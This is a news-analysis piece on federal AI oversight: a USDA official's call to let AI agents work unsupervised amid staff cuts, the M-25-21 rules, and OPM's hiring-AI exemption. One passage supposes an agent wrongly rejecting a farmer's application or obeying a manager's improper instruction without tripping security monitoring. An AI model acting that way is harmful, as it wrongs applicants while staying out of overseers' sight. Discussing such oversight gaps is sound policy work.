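Officials usually answer worries about AI by promising to keep a human in the loop. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a technology program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called this "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He said staff would have to let the tools do the work and "then report back to us".

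Rojas's department had lost 643 technology workers through deferred resignation alone, and he proposed giving AI more freedom because too few people remained to supervise it. Most fears about AI and federal jobs concern the reverse, that agencies will remove people because AI can work without them. Rojas was giving his own view, and nothing suggests that the department has adopted it as policy.

Rojas would let AI agents run unsupervised only where an agency had a good system for managing risk, had analyzed its networks and had set up a buffer zone to protect its internal systems. He would give the agents "minimal privileges, minimal role." The agency would monitor the tools and networks continuously and follow "zero-trust" principles, which require verifying every request for access, even from inside the network. He also called for national regulation of AI.

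These safeguards suit the security work that Rojas does. They can stop an agent from reading a database it shouldn't access, or limit the damage if an attacker takes control of the agent. They are much less useful against a bad decision that the agent has permission to make. An agent would not set off a security alarm if it wrongly rejected a farmer's application using only the files it was supposed to read, or if it followed an improper instruction from a manager.

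Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same conference for keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child and said "you are still responsible for the consequences". Five months earlier, the judge in the humanities grants case had reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT's answers.

The White House budget office set the current rules in an April 2025 memo, M-25-21. They are strictest for "high-impact" AI, broadly meaning systems that are a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their likely effects and watch for harm afterward, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). M-25-21 also requires human oversight suited to each high-impact use. Rojas's approach could therefore be acceptable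 for routine network maintenance, but an agency that let an AI agent decide benefit applications alone would struggle to justify that under the rules.

Agencies must follow extra rules for AI systems they classify as high-impact. In August 2026 OPM advised them that AI for evaluating job applicants generally doesn't fall into that category, even though the budget office presumes that AI used for employment decisions does. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review becomes the basis for the decision. It said some agencies had been "overly cautious" and reminded them that they can also use high-impact systems if they follow the extra rules.

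OPM's argument holds if the official makes the decision, reading each application and sometimes disagreeing with the model. An official with 300 applications to review in an afternoon may only be approving the model's ranking, and the agency could still treat the system as exempt from the required testing and monitoring. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer guidance but warned that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without counting as high-impact. Agencies had often used similar reasoning in their latest inventories, so the 445 high-impact uses they reported probably leave out some systems that greatly affect people.

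The exemption therefore relies on careful human review, but agencies have fewer people to do it. The exemption also affects who joins the government, since agencies can now use AI to summarize and recommend applicants for the jobs career officials left in 2025.
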